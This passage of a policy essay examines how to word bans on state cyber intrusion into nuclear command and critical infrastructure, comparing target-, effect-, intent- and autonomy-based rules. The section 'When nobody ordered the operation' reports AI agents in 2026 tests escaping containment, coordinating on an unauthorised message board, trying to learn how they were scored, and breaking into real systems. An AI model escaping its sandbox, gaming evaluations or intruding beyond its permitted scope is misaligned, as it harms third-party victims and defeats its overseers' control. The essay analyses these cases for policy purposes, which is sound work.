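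For this reason, the term "AI-enabled" adds little to a ban on disrupting a water supply. The amount of AI does matter to whether people remain in control of an operation they started, and the levels that researchers have proposed for AI agents are more relevant to that question.

### When nobody ordered the operation

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. In the largest case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

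Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

People at these companies started the tests, but nobody chose the real victims. If an agent had strayed into a Chinese power company instead, probably no government would have "conducted or knowingly supported" the intrusion. The export-control standard, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, would not help much either, because Anthropic's staff apparently didn't know about the connection. A ban based on intent would not cover the case at all.

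A government's own tests are easier to judge. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what its army does, even when soldiers exceed their orders, and the same should apply to AI agents that the army runs. Otherwise, a general could avoid a ban by giving an agent a vague goal and not asking how the agent achieved it.

The Chinese power company would also have to decide whether an intrusion from an American company's servers was a test or an attack, and the two might look the same. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) asks what should happen "when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target" and suggests that talks could help the two countries tell accidents from intended uses.

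A ban could treat running an agent that can break into networks as a use of that agent, wherever the agent ends up. The operator would have to isolate the agent, keep its logs, and report an escape quickly. The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments planned in September 2026 could carry such reports. Logs would be especially valuable because they can show that an agent entered by mistake and what it changed, but the government receiving them would need a reason to believe they were complete.

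### Four ways to write the ban

The table compares four wordings. "These networks" means the networks of nuclear command and critical infrastructure, and the test agent in the third case belongs to an army.

| Wording | Spies copy files from a missile-warning network | Hackers wait inside a water utility and change nothing | A test agent strays into a power company | People shut down a hospital after AI drafts one email |
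|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: "No state may enter these networks" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, even by mistake | Forbidden |
| Effect: "No state may disrupt these networks" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless something stops working | Forbidden |
| Intent: "No state may enter these networks in order to disrupt them" | Allowed | Forbidden, if anyone can prove the purpose | Allowed | Forbidden |
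| Autonomy: "No state may let AI enter these networks unless a person approves each step" | Allowed if people did it or approved each step | Allowed if people did it or approved each step | Forbidden | Allowed |

Effect is the easiest to prove, because engineers can usually establish that a pump stopped and why. But a ban based on effect would apply too late for nuclear command, where a false suspicion can do harm before anything breaks. Intent best matches what governments fear, but the experience with Volt Typhoon and the Obama–Xi pledge suggests that governments would argue about intent for years.

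The wording on autonomy is the only one specific to AI, and it works worst. It allows the attack on the hospital, and victims usually can't tell whether a person approved each step. It makes more sense as an extra duty on whoever runs AI agents.

For civilian infrastructure, drafters could combine a rule based on effect with one based on target, forbidding any disruption of the facilities on the agreed list and any presence in their control systems. Some spying would remain lawful, and no one would have to prove an intruder's purpose.

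### Whether to ban all intrusion into nuclear command

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that nuclear powers agree to stay out of one another's nuclear command systems. The ban would apply with or without AI and make no exception for spying.

Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) gives reasons for such a ban. A government might mistake spying for an attack on its deterrent, malware might spread by accident from conventional systems to nuclear ones, or a third party might break in and the wrong country be blamed. An AI agent adds to the risk of accidental spread because it can choose its own route through a network. Acton thinks governments could reduce these risks in the short term by restraining their own operations or agreeing on norms.

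The main objection to prohibiting these operations is that governments want the intelligence they provide. An American president in a crisis would like to know whether China is preparing to launch, and reliable evidence that it isn't could prevent a war. Some officials also hope to disable an enemy's missiles before launch, as the United States reportedly tried to do with North Korean missile tests. Governments also couldn't check that their rivals had stopped, because the most skilful intruders are the least likely to be caught.

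A ban that governments secretly broke could make a crisis worse. Today, officials who find an intruder in a command network can assume it is probably a spy. If both countries had promised to stay out of each other's command networks, the same discovery would look more like the start of an attack.

This is a good argument against a broad ban, such as one covering every office where officers plan nuclear operations. It is weaker for the systems that carry attack warnings and launch orders. Governments can learn about an enemy's preparations in other ways, such as satellite pictures of missile bases and submarine ports, and an intruder who damages a warning system by mistake could cause the war that the spying was supposed to prevent. A ban would also stop officials from using these intrusions to disable missiles, but that possibility is what makes the other country fear for its deterrent.

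A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could also require a government accused of interference to respond, and to turn over the logs if one of its AI agents was responsible. Such an agreement would be useful even if the two governments never agreed to stop spying.
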